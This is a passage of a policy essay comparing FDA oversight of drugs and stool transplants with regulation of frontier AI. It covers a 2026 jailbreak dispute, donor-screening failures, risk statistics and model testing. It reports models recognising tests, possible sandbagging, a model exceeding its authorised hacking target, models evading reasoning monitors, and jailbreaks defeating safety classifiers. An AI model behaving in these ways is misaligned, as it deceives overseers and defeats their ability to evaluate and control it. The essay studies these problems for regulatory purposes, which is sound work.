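Administration officials described the jailbreak as far more serious. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to the company replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Another official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls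 "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The official explanation came later, in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger. Anthropic's claim is easy to check because the company names the models it tested, but it had a great deal of money at stake.

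On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

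By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

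### How a clinical hold would have differed

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay or suspend a trial. During a hold, no new participants may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their safety. Fable was already on sale, so a recall might be a closer match, but a regulator would need the power to impose a hold during a trial.

| | Clinical hold | June 2026 directive |
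|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rules written for drug trials | Export-control powers new to this use |
| Discussion beforehand | Yes, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Hours of calls, whose content the two sides dispute |
| Reasons | Brief ones at once, a written explanation within 30 days | No specific reasons in the letter |
| Scope | Named studies | All foreign nationals, and in practice all users |
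| Standard for lifting it | The sponsor corrects the stated problems or otherwise satisfies the FDA | None published |
| Deadline for a reply | 30 days after the sponsor's complete response | None |
| Ways to challenge it | Reconsideration within the FDA, sometimes with outside advisers | Talks with officials, a licence application or a lawsuit |

The legal basis for the directive looks weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export.

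Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that foreign companies can extract some of the technology by training their own models on Fable's answers. But export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude a program's machine-readable code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as a release if machine-readable code does not. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

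The directive was quicker than a clinical hold might have been. The suspension lasted 18 days, while the FDA can take 30 days to put its reasons for a hold in writing and another 30 to answer the sponsor's response. The FDA can also end a trial immediately if it sees a substantial danger to health, and hold a hearing only afterwards. If officials were right that the jailbreak opened up all of the model's hacking abilities, ordering the suspension before debating it was defensible.

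The government had not told Anthropic of a problem it could fix. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence supported the decision, whether other models could do the same things, what would justify lifting the controls and who would decide. The FDA's rules for holds would have settled the last two questions in advance. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asks whether the company had a chance to fix the problem first.

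Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that this improvised process may be worse than an "FDA for AI", which he would also oppose. He says an agency like the FDA at least has to give technical reasons, publish them and hear appeals. This is mostly fair, but it overstates how open the trial stage is. The FDA sends its explanation of a hold to the sponsor, so an exact copy of the rule would have given the reasons to Anthropic but not to the public.

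Customers also needed an explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that companies with Fable built into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. An AI hold should therefore come with a public summary that leaves out the details of any attack. The regulator should also be able to suspend one function. If the concern was a single hacking technique, officials could have ordered Anthropic to send such requests to an older model while it fixed the problem, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

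Officials would still need to agree on how bad a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic is working on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the current version, a jailbreak scores higher if it takes the user further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. The scale would have been useful in June, but because it measures against existing tools, a serious weakness could get a low score if competitors' models have it too. The whole industry could then become more dangerous without any one release looking unusual.

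### When the regulator misses its deadline

When the FDA is slow to review an IND, the risk falls mainly on the participants, because the trial can start after 30 days even if nobody at the agency has looked at the file. This is tolerable in phase 1, which exposes perhaps 80 people who have agreed to take part in a study that an ethics board has approved. The FDA can also impose a hold the day after the trial starts.

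The FDA's silence does not count as permission when the stakes are higher. A sponsor can't restart a suspended trial just because the agency has missed its 30-day deadline to reply. And since 1962, no company has been able to put a new drug on the market by waiting for the deadline to pass.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law published in June 2026, would let a much bigger step, public release, go ahead even if the government hadn't responded in time. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

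In a clause-by-clause commentary on the proposal, Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. If the agency could evaluate two models at a time and developers submitted four, two might reach the public unexamined. Developers would also have little reason to help the agency keep up. The clause doesn't mention incomplete submissions, although under a similar rule, thalidomide was kept off the market because Kelsey could send back an incomplete application.

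There is a good argument for some limit on delay. If a developer must wait for approval, an agency can stop a product by doing nothing, which leaves the developer with no decision to appeal. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices the benefits it lost when they held up a product. A slow review of a model that helps hospitals repair their software could leave those hospitals open to attack for months.

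Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems right for a public release, but CAISI should get only one extension and have to explain it in writing. If it missed the second deadline, the law could treat that as a refusal, which the developer could challenge in court. Alternatively, the law could let the developer move up one stage, say from a few hundred users to several thousand. Either option would put pressure on the agency without exposing everyone to an unexamined model.

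Funding matters as much as the default. A House draft bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, in return for target dates for reviews. AI developers could pay similar fees, but an agency that depends on a few companies for its budget may find it harder to refuse them.

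## Measuring the risk: infection from a donor and harm from a model

A regulator needs some idea of how likely a product is to hurt people to decide sensibly whether to stop a trial or let it grow. Doctors giving fecal transplants tested donors for dangerous microbes beforehand and counted the patients who fell ill afterwards. AI developers similarly test a model for dangerous abilities and then watch for incidents. Donor testing and patient counts both missed infections from stool, and most of the reasons apply to AI too.

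### Screening donors against a list

A would-be stool donor answers a questionnaire about health and exposure to infection, then gives blood and stool, which a laboratory tests for particular microbes. The Dutch screening list in *Protocol for a pilot randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial* includes bacteria such as *Salmonella*, several kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, viruses such as norovirus, and parasites such as *Giardia*.

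Few people qualify as stool donors. OpenBiome (2020) reported accepting 2.5% of prospective donors, and *Challenges and costs of donor screening for fecal microbiota transplantations* reports a rate of 10% for a group of clinical trials. Most of the healthy volunteers in those trials failed the stool test, usually because of parasites, though it isn't clear that all of these parasites are harmful.

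Donors who feel well can still carry gut pathogens. *Identification and Analysis of Asymptomatic Pathogen Carriage in Stool Donors* (Tomkovich, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that supplies stool for Vowst. Staff interviewed 2,716 candidates by phone, and 103 became regular donors. Over 14 months the program ran 1,196 tests for gut pathogens, and 12.4% came back positive. Only eight of the tests were on people with diarrhea, and one of those was positive, so nearly all the positive results came from people without diarrhea. Some of the positive results were probably false, particularly for norovirus.

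The microbes a donor carries also change over time. In one program, a quarter of the active donors carried drug-resistant bacteria at some point while taking part, according to the review *Fecal microbiota transplantation*. A bank therefore has to keep testing donors it has already accepted, and each test finds only the microbes it was designed to find.

### The drug-resistant infections of 2019

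In spring 2019, two men in separate trials at Massachusetts General Hospital swallowed capsules made from the same donor's stool. Both developed bloodstream infections with a strain of *E. coli* that produces extended-spectrum beta-lactamase (ESBL), an enzyme that makes many common antibiotics ineffective. *Drug-Resistant E. coli Bacteremia Transmitted by Fecal Microbiota Transplant* (DeFilipp, Bloom and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) describes the cases.

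The first man, aged 69, had cirrhosis of the liver. He fell ill 17 days after his last dose and recovered after treatment with a stronger antibiotic. The second, aged 73, had a blood cancer and took the capsules before and after a stem cell transplant. He developed a fever eight days after his last dose and died two days later.

The hospital had kept enough material to trace the infections. Notify Library's *Drug-Resistant E. coli Bacteremia Transmitted by Fecal Microbiota Transplant*, a record of the case in a database of transplant-related harms, reports that all three lots of the donor's capsules contained ESBL-producing *E. coli*. Frozen stool collected from the two men before treatment contained none. The researchers sequenced bacteria from the donor's stool and the patients' blood and found that they differed by at most one letter of DNA, which is very strong evidence that the transplants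 transmitted the bacteria.

In *Drug-Resistant E. coli Bacteremia Transmitted by Fecal Microbiota Transplant*, a review of the paper, Lofgren reports that 22 people had received capsules from this donor. The hospital tested stool from 19 of them after treatment, and nine carried ESBL-producing bacteria. The other carriers didn't fall ill, and some may have picked up the bacteria elsewhere. But if the two men had been healthier, probably nobody would have noticed that the donor was passing on a dangerous strain.

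The donor had no known risk factors and had passed every required test, but those tests didn't cover ESBL-producing bacteria. The hospital made the capsules in November 2018 and added an ESBL test in January 2019, after an FDA review of another trial there, but it didn't test the capsules already in its freezer. CIDRAP's *Paper details patient death tied to fecal transplant* quotes the researchers' explanation: "We were not directed by regulators to test stored materials". When the two men took the capsules, the hospital already had a test that would probably have detected the bacteria.

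The FDA issued a public alert on 13 June 2019 and halted some trials until they improved their screening. Five days later it published the details. Sponsors had until 15 July to start testing stool for four groups of drug-resistant bacteria and to exclude people at higher risk of carrying them, such as health care workers and recent hospital patients. They also had to quarantine stored stool until they had tested it, which closed the screening gap at Massachusetts General.

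### The stool-bank alert of 2020

OpenBiome was already testing for ESBL-producing bacteria before the two cases. In October 2019 its chief medical officer, Majdi Osman, cited more than 50,000 treatments with no reported serious harm from the material. Less than five months later, FDA's *Safety Alert Regarding Use of Fecal Microbiota for Transplantation* (2020) linked six infections to OpenBiome.

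Four patients, all treated with stool from one donor, had *E. coli* that produces Shiga toxin, which can cause painful, bloody diarrhea. OpenBiome had tested this donor several times with an immunoassay, which detects the toxin itself, always with a negative result. The bank had kept a sample of every unit it made, so it could test the stool these four patients had received. The immunoassay was negative again, but a PCR test, which detects the genes for the toxin, was positive for all four.

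The other two patients had weakened immune systems and had received stool from two different donors. Both patients had a type called enteropathogenic *E. coli*, and the stored samples contained it too. OpenBiome hadn't tested donors for this type because it expected few healthy American adults to carry it. Tomkovich and colleagues later found it in 3.5% of their tests, more often than any other pathogen.

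The evidence is weaker than in the 2019 cases. Nobody had kept bacteria from the patients, so researchers couldn't compare the DNA with that of the donors' bacteria, and the FDA said only that it suspected transmission. It is also unclear whether an infection killed anyone. Two other people who had received stool from the first donor had died before the bank knew of any infections, and nobody had tested them for the toxin-producing strain. A day after the alert, FDA's *Update to March 12, 2020 Safety Alert Regarding Use of Fecal Microbiota* (2020) reported that the stored sample for one was negative and the sample for the other was positive. OpenBiome said that the second patient's doctor had blamed heart failure. That may well be right, but doctors are unlikely to look for another cause of death in a frail patient who has an obvious one.

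OpenBiome put the donor's stool on hold after the first report and recalled it after the second. Two more reports followed. In April the FDA required genetic tests for both types of *E. coli* before and after each run of donations, no more than 60 days apart. The stool had to stay in quarantine until both results were negative. This time the FDA made clear that the rules also covered doctors working under the exemption.

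### Harm that takes years to appear

These infections appeared soon enough for doctors to connect them with the treatment. A cancer that appeared 20 years later would be much harder to trace. In *Transmission and clearance of potential procarcinogenic bacteria during fecal microbiota transplantation*, Drewes, Corona and colleagues studied whether donors can pass on three kinds of gut bacteria that may promote cancer. They point out that donor screening covers only a limited number of pathogens.

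Long-term studies have mostly been reassuring but small. The review *Fecal Microbiota Transplantation in the Treatment Strategy of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* describes a study of 447 people with a median follow-up of 3.7 years. It attributed no deaths to the transplant and found three new cases of inflammatory bowel disease. *Long-Term Safety Following Faecal Microbiota Transplantation* followed 280 people for up to five years and found no difference in survival between those who received donor stool and those who received a fixed mixture of bacteria. However, its confidence interval includes a death rate 56% higher with donor stool. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a late disease that both treatments caused.

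### What a clean record can prove

Nobody in the Amsterdam trial caught an infection from the stool, and OpenBiome's first 50,000 treatments led to no reports of one. Statisticians use a simple method called the rule of three to work out how high the risk could still be after such a record.

Suppose that every patient has the same chance, *p*, of some harm, and that one patient's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that a single patient escapes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

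(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

If no events occur among 1,000 patients, the upper bound on the risk is 0.3%. If none occur among a million users of an AI model, it is 3 in a million. Even with that low bound, there could be up to 3,000 events if a billion people then use the model, though there could also be none. The rule doesn't measure how bad each event would be.

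By the same rule, the long-term studies can rule out little. Ooijevaar and colleagues found no new cancers among 34 patients, so the upper bound on the risk of a new cancer is about 9%.

OpenBiome's record is a good test of the rule. No reports in 50,000 treatments puts the ceiling at 6 infections per 100,000. At that rate, the next 5,000 or so treatments should have produced about 0.3 infections, and the chance of six or more would have been less than one in a million. Six reports arrived. The arithmetic was fine, but the rule depends on assumptions that didn't hold:

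- **Independence.** One person's result must not be linked to another's. Four of OpenBiome's six patients shared a donor.
- **A constant rate.** Future users must face the same risk as the people already counted. OpenBiome's risk changed whenever it took on a donor or a donor picked up a new microbe.
- **Complete detection.** Somebody must notice and report every event. OpenBiome relied on doctors to test sick patients and tell the bank, so some earlier infections may have gone unreported.
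- **A known harm.** People must know what they are looking for. Few doctors would have tested for a type of *E. coli* that they thought healthy donors hardly ever carried.

### One donor, or one model, for everyone

The earlier comparison of stool banks with individual doctors showed that sharing a donor can leave the average harm unchanged while making the worst accident much larger. Sharing a donor also makes a clean safety record less informative.

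Suppose that 1 donor in 1,000 is infectious despite screening, and that everyone who receives that donor's stool becomes infected. The first figure is plausible. Sui, Yang and colleagues found toxin-producing *E. coli* in 10 of 3,987 samples from healthy people in China, or about 1 in 400 (*Characteristics of Shiga Toxin-Producing Escherichia coli Circulating in Asymptomatic Food Handlers*, 2023), and screening should catch some of those carriers.

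| | 100 patients, 100 donors | 100 patients, one donor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected infections | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one infection | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 catch it | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The shared donor usually makes the bank look safer, since 999 times out of 1,000 nobody is infected. But 100 healthy patients who shared one donor are evidence about that donor only, not about 100 donors. Suppose a bank treats 1,000 people with stool from ten donors and nobody is infected. Applying the rule of three to the 1,000 patients gives a ceiling of 0.3%, but for the share of the bank's future donors who will be infectious, *n* is 10 and the ceiling is about 26%.

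An infectious donor doesn't infect every patient. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of patients per donor and *r* measures how strongly the results of patients with the same donor are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 patients per donor, even a weak correlation of 0.1 means that 1,000 patients provide only about as much evidence as 92 independent ones.

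A frontier model is like a single donor for everyone. The developer copies one set of weights to all its servers, so a flaw in one copy is in every copy. If a million people use the model safely, that is strong evidence about how often ordinary use causes harm, but much weaker evidence about flaws that ordinary use doesn't trigger. Such a flaw may cause no harm for months, until someone publishes a way around the safeguards and thousands of people try it in the same week. A regulator trying to predict whether the developer's next model will contain a hidden flaw has only one observation from those million users, because they all used the same model.

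One benefit of sharing is that a developer can fix a model on its own servers for everyone at once. OpenBiome could recall unused stool, but not stool that patients had already received.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers have to assess the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, so they measure what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has to add safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with these two models in November. Both models reached the Critical threshold for hacking and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to reach High for AI self-improvement, the company's category for a model's ability to speed up AI research.

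Testing a model for danger is more like testing a donor for infection than counting sick patients. A positive result means that the danger is present, but how much harm follows depends on who uses the model and whether the safeguards work.

Drug regulators often rely on indirect measures too. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields regulators now approve most new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, such as tumor size, which doctors can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. Critics dispute how well some of these work, but researchers can later check them against deaths. Nobody has comparable data linking scores on a hacking test to the number of attacks that follow. Until somebody does, a threshold can show that a model needs strong safeguards, but not how many people it is likely to harm.

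### Attackers and bystanders

Unlike donor bacteria, people who want to misuse a model study its safeguards and look for ways around them, so the rate of harm can't be assumed to stay constant. A million ordinary customers may never type the request that gets past a safeguard before one attacker finds it and posts it online.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts at a dangerous task. An attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the rule of three in reverse, since 3 divided by 1% is 300. A real attacker would probably do better, because they would learn something about the safeguard from each failure. The developer can limit the number of tries by closing accounts after repeated attempts. That number matters as much as the percentage blocked, so a regulator needs both in a trial report.

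The assumption of complete detection fails for harm to people who don't use the model, because the developer may never hear about the victims. The number of users is also the wrong *n* for calculating the rate of harm to outsiders. A regulator would need to know how many people each user could reach, and a hacking tool might reach anyone with a computer.

### Risks without usable probabilities

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Researchers have studied it for decades and know how to detect it and what it leads to, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common it is. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical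 uncertainty" for a still harder situation, in which people can't list all the possible outcomes.

Stool transplants have involved all three. Doctors can estimate how many healthy people carry toxin-producing *E. coli*. They know that gut bacteria might promote cancer years after a transplant, but have no good estimate of how likely this is. Before the end of 2019, no donor questionnaire could have covered COVID-19. The physician Martin Blaser warned, in an editorial on the 2019 infections summarised by MDedge, that doctors may not recognise a new pathogen until it is already in a patient.

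The worst possible harms from frontier AI mostly belong in the second and third groups. We can describe a model that helps a terrorist make a virus, but there is no series of past cases from which to estimate how often this would happen. The rule of three doesn't help much, because the absence of past cases is weak evidence when the models and the people who can use them change every few months.

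Developers try to fill the gap with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

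They argue that perhaps the biggest obstacle to an FDA for AI is that AI testing doesn't fit the "large samples and well-defined risks" of drug regulation well. They seem right about catastrophic harm. The argument is less true of everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, which are common enough that a regulator could count them in something close to an ordinary trial.

### Models that know they are being tested

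Unlike a liver in a clinical trial, a language model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported in October that about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included comments from the model that it suspected a test, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the result an "urgent sign" that the company needed more realistic tests.

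According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future versions will always detect when they are being tested. This goes further than the result supports, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a safety test.

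A drop in how often models mention being tested isn't necessarily good news either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might be less aware of tests or only less likely to mention them.

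This breaks the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests, but it recognized 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 100 were informative, so the ceiling on its rate of bad behavior is 3% rather than 0.3%. If it recognized all of them, there is no ceiling. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies. Awareness doesn't prove that a model changed its behavior for the test, since it may have behaved the same way anyway.

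One of OpenAI's results shows the difficulty. The company gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier answer outside the area they had permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the result, partly because Astra may have recognised the trap. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of this work, and the card's change log now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

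A result of 0% also means little without the number of tests. Even with zero failures in 50 tests, the true failure rate could be about 6%. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items" for another of Astra's tests, which measures how often it makes things up. The FDA would be unlikely to accept results from a drug sponsor that left out the number of patients.

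### Tests that models outgrow

Some tests have become too easy for AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

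If every task in a test takes eight hours or less, the test can't distinguish a model that can handle 20-hour tasks from one that can handle 200-hour tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so that score gives only a minimum for its ability. A threshold set above the test's maximum score would be useless because no model could reach it. Longer tasks fix this for a while, but someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a person.

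Even a clear improvement on a test can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish how much better the model was in practice at finding them. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would want to know both, since an attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it.

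A low score can mislead too. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model may just have been a little worse. But if a model could recognise a test of dangerous knowledge and fail it on purpose, a capability threshold would rely largely on the model's honesty.

### What AI testers can do that drug trials can't

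AI testers have some large advantages over doctors. A drug trial can treat each patient only once under the same conditions, while a developer can give exact copies of a model the same task a million times. An automated tester can rewind a conversation and try something else from the same point. Testers can also isolate a model and try as hard as they like to make it cause harm, whereas no ethics board would let doctors give patients contaminated stool to see who falls ill.

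These repeated runs are inexpensive, but they can create false confidence. A million runs of one request can give a very precise failure rate for that request and reveal almost nothing about a differently worded one. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a run. If a tester rewinds a conversation twice and the model misbehaves in one of the three versions, the rate could be 100% if any failure counts, 33% if the tester takes the average, or 0% if the tester keeps only the last version. The developer should choose how to count before seeing the results.

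Testers can also switch off one safeguard at a time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, did this with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, in an assessment that took less than three weeks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the same underlying model, including one without the separate classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening, while versions with all the safeguards on refused every one. An ordinary test of the finished product would therefore have missed how little protection the model itself offered. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

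Researchers can also look inside a model, where they might find signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treats a conversation as a test, even when it doesn't say so. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly used such methods on small models, and that it was still unclear how much they would reveal about large ones. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is easier but is becoming less reliable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning.

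Developers can also keep an exact copy of every model they release, much as OpenBiome kept a sample of every unit of stool. The copy doesn't run out, and investigators who have the records of an incident can replay it on the model that caused it. When someone invents a better test, the developer can run it on every model still in use. A regulator should require this retesting, because the men at Massachusetts General took capsules that the hospital could have tested months earlier.

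## Moving from trial to licence: Rebyota and Vowst

Rebyota and Vowst each failed its first placebo-controlled trial. Vowst then clearly succeeded in a second trial. Rebyota's second result was weaker, and the FDA licensed it after it met only the lower of two thresholds that the agency had agreed to in advance.

### Rebyota's early trials

Rebyota is a liquid made from one donor's stool. It comes in a 150-millilitre bag, and a health worker runs it into the patient's rectum through a tube. Its developer, Rebiotix, filed an IND in March 2013, two months before the FDA's public workshop. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wang, 2022), the FDA's explanation of the approval, dates the product's fast-track status to 21 May 2013. That is about a month earlier than in Lietzan's account and before the agency relaxed its IND requirement, so the designation is poor evidence that the exemption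 did not deter the company.

In the trials, patients generally took antibiotics until their diarrhea was under control and then received the stool. Success meant no *C. difficile* diarrhea for the next eight weeks.

| Trial | Design | Success with Rebyota | Success in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013-001 | Everyone knew the treatment | 16 of 32 (50%) after one dose | None |
| 2014-01 | Double-blind | 25 of 44 (57%) on one dose, 25 of 45 (56%) on two | 19 of 44 (43%) on placebo |
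| 2015-01 | Everyone knew the treatment | 112 of 142 (79%) on two doses | 23 of 75 (31%) among past patients on antibiotics |
| 2017-01 (PUNCH CD3) | Double-blind | 126 of 177 (71%) on one dose | 53 of 85 (62%) on placebo |
| 2019-01 | Everyone knew the treatment | 113 of 154 (73%), early results | None |

The 2014 trial mainly compared two doses with placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about a quarter of the time, so the trial failed. One dose had done as well as two, and Rebiotix continued developing the single dose.

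Rebyota outperformed the comparison group by 48 percentage points when the company used old medical records for comparison, and by between 9 and 14 when it used a placebo. Only 5 of the 72 patients from the records with complete histories had had more than three *C. difficile* infections, compared with about half of the people who received Rebyota, according to *Durable reduction of Clostridioides difficile infection recurrence and microbiome restoration*. Having fewer previous infections should have favored the comparison group, yet it did far worse than either placebo group. A regulator who had seen only the 2015 trial would have thought Rebyota several times more effective than it probably is.

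### PUNCH CD3 and the borrowed patients

Rebiotix had planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each, but the first enrolled patients slowly even after the company added many more hospitals and clinics. In its briefing for the FDA's advisers, Rebiotix estimated that a second trial would take at least another six years. The FDA suggested a Bayesian design, which combines new results with earlier ones, so that a single trial might be enough.

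PUNCH CD3 randomly assigned 289 patients to Rebyota or placebo in a 2:1 ratio, and the main analysis covered 262 of them. The success rate was 8.8 percentage points higher with Rebyota than with placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points worse than placebo to 21 points better, so the trial alone didn't show that Rebyota works.

Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety Fecal Microbiota, Live (RBX2660)*, explain how the analysis borrowed from the 2014 trial:

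1. It started with the earlier results for one dose and for placebo. Under the definitions used in PUNCH CD3, these were 25 successes among 39 patients and 19 among 43.
2. It assumed that the two trials were related but not identical, as if someone had drawn both from a larger family of similar trials. Statisticians call such trials exchangeable.
3. It let the data determine how much to borrow. The more closely the results of the two trials agreed, the more the earlier patients counted.
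4. It produced a range of possible differences between Rebyota and placebo, with a probability for each.
5. It added up the probability of every difference in Rebyota's favor and compared the total with the agreed bars.

The estimated success rates were 70.6% with Rebyota and 57.5% with placebo, a difference of 13.1 points. The true difference had a 95% probability of lying between 2.3 and 24.0 points. The probability that Rebyota was better than placebo was 99.1%, but the probability that it was better by more than 10 points was only about 72%.

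*A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products* gives slightly different figures, 70.4% and 58.1%, from the company's first analysis. The FDA then asked for another analysis that defined patients and outcomes the same way in both trials. Both analyses led to the same conclusion, which lessens the usual concern about changing an analysis after seeing the results.

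Borrowing data from the 2014 trial hardly changed the estimate for Rebyota, which had been 71.2% in PUNCH CD3 alone, but it lowered the estimate for placebo from 62.4% to 57.5%, because placebo patients had done much worse in the earlier trial. So the whole increase in Rebyota's apparent benefit came from the earlier placebo group.

That is a reason for caution, because the earlier patients had generally been through more infections. Most had relapsed at least twice, while a third of the patients in PUNCH CD3 were being treated for their first recurrence. The company and the FDA also knew the 2014 results when they decided to use them. But they settled on the method before anyone saw the results of PUNCH CD3, the two trials tested the same product at the same dose, and ignoring the earlier trial would have wasted relevant data from 82 patients.

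### The two bars and the committee's vote

The analysis had two thresholds for the probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. The FDA regarded the higher one, 99.93%, as equivalent to two successful trials, and the lower one, 97.5%, as equivalent to one. Before the analysis, the agency had concluded that meeting the higher threshold would be enough to show that Rebyota worked. Rebyota met only the lower one, so the agency had to decide what to do.

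Wang lists four considerations that persuaded the reviewers. Recurrent infection is serious, and the alternatives were limited. Unlicensed stool had made it hard to recruit patients for placebo-controlled trials. Success rates in PUNCH CD3 resembled those in Rebyota's other trials and in randomised trials of ordinary FMT.

The argument about enrollment is the weakest. It explains why the evidence was thin but doesn't make it stronger, and the FDA's own exemption had helped cause the problem. Similar success rates are weak evidence too, because 62% of people on placebo also succeeded. The best argument for approval is that randomised trials of ordinary FMT, such as the Amsterdam trial, had already shown a benefit from much the same material. Given those results, one modestly positive trial of a standardised version seems just enough.

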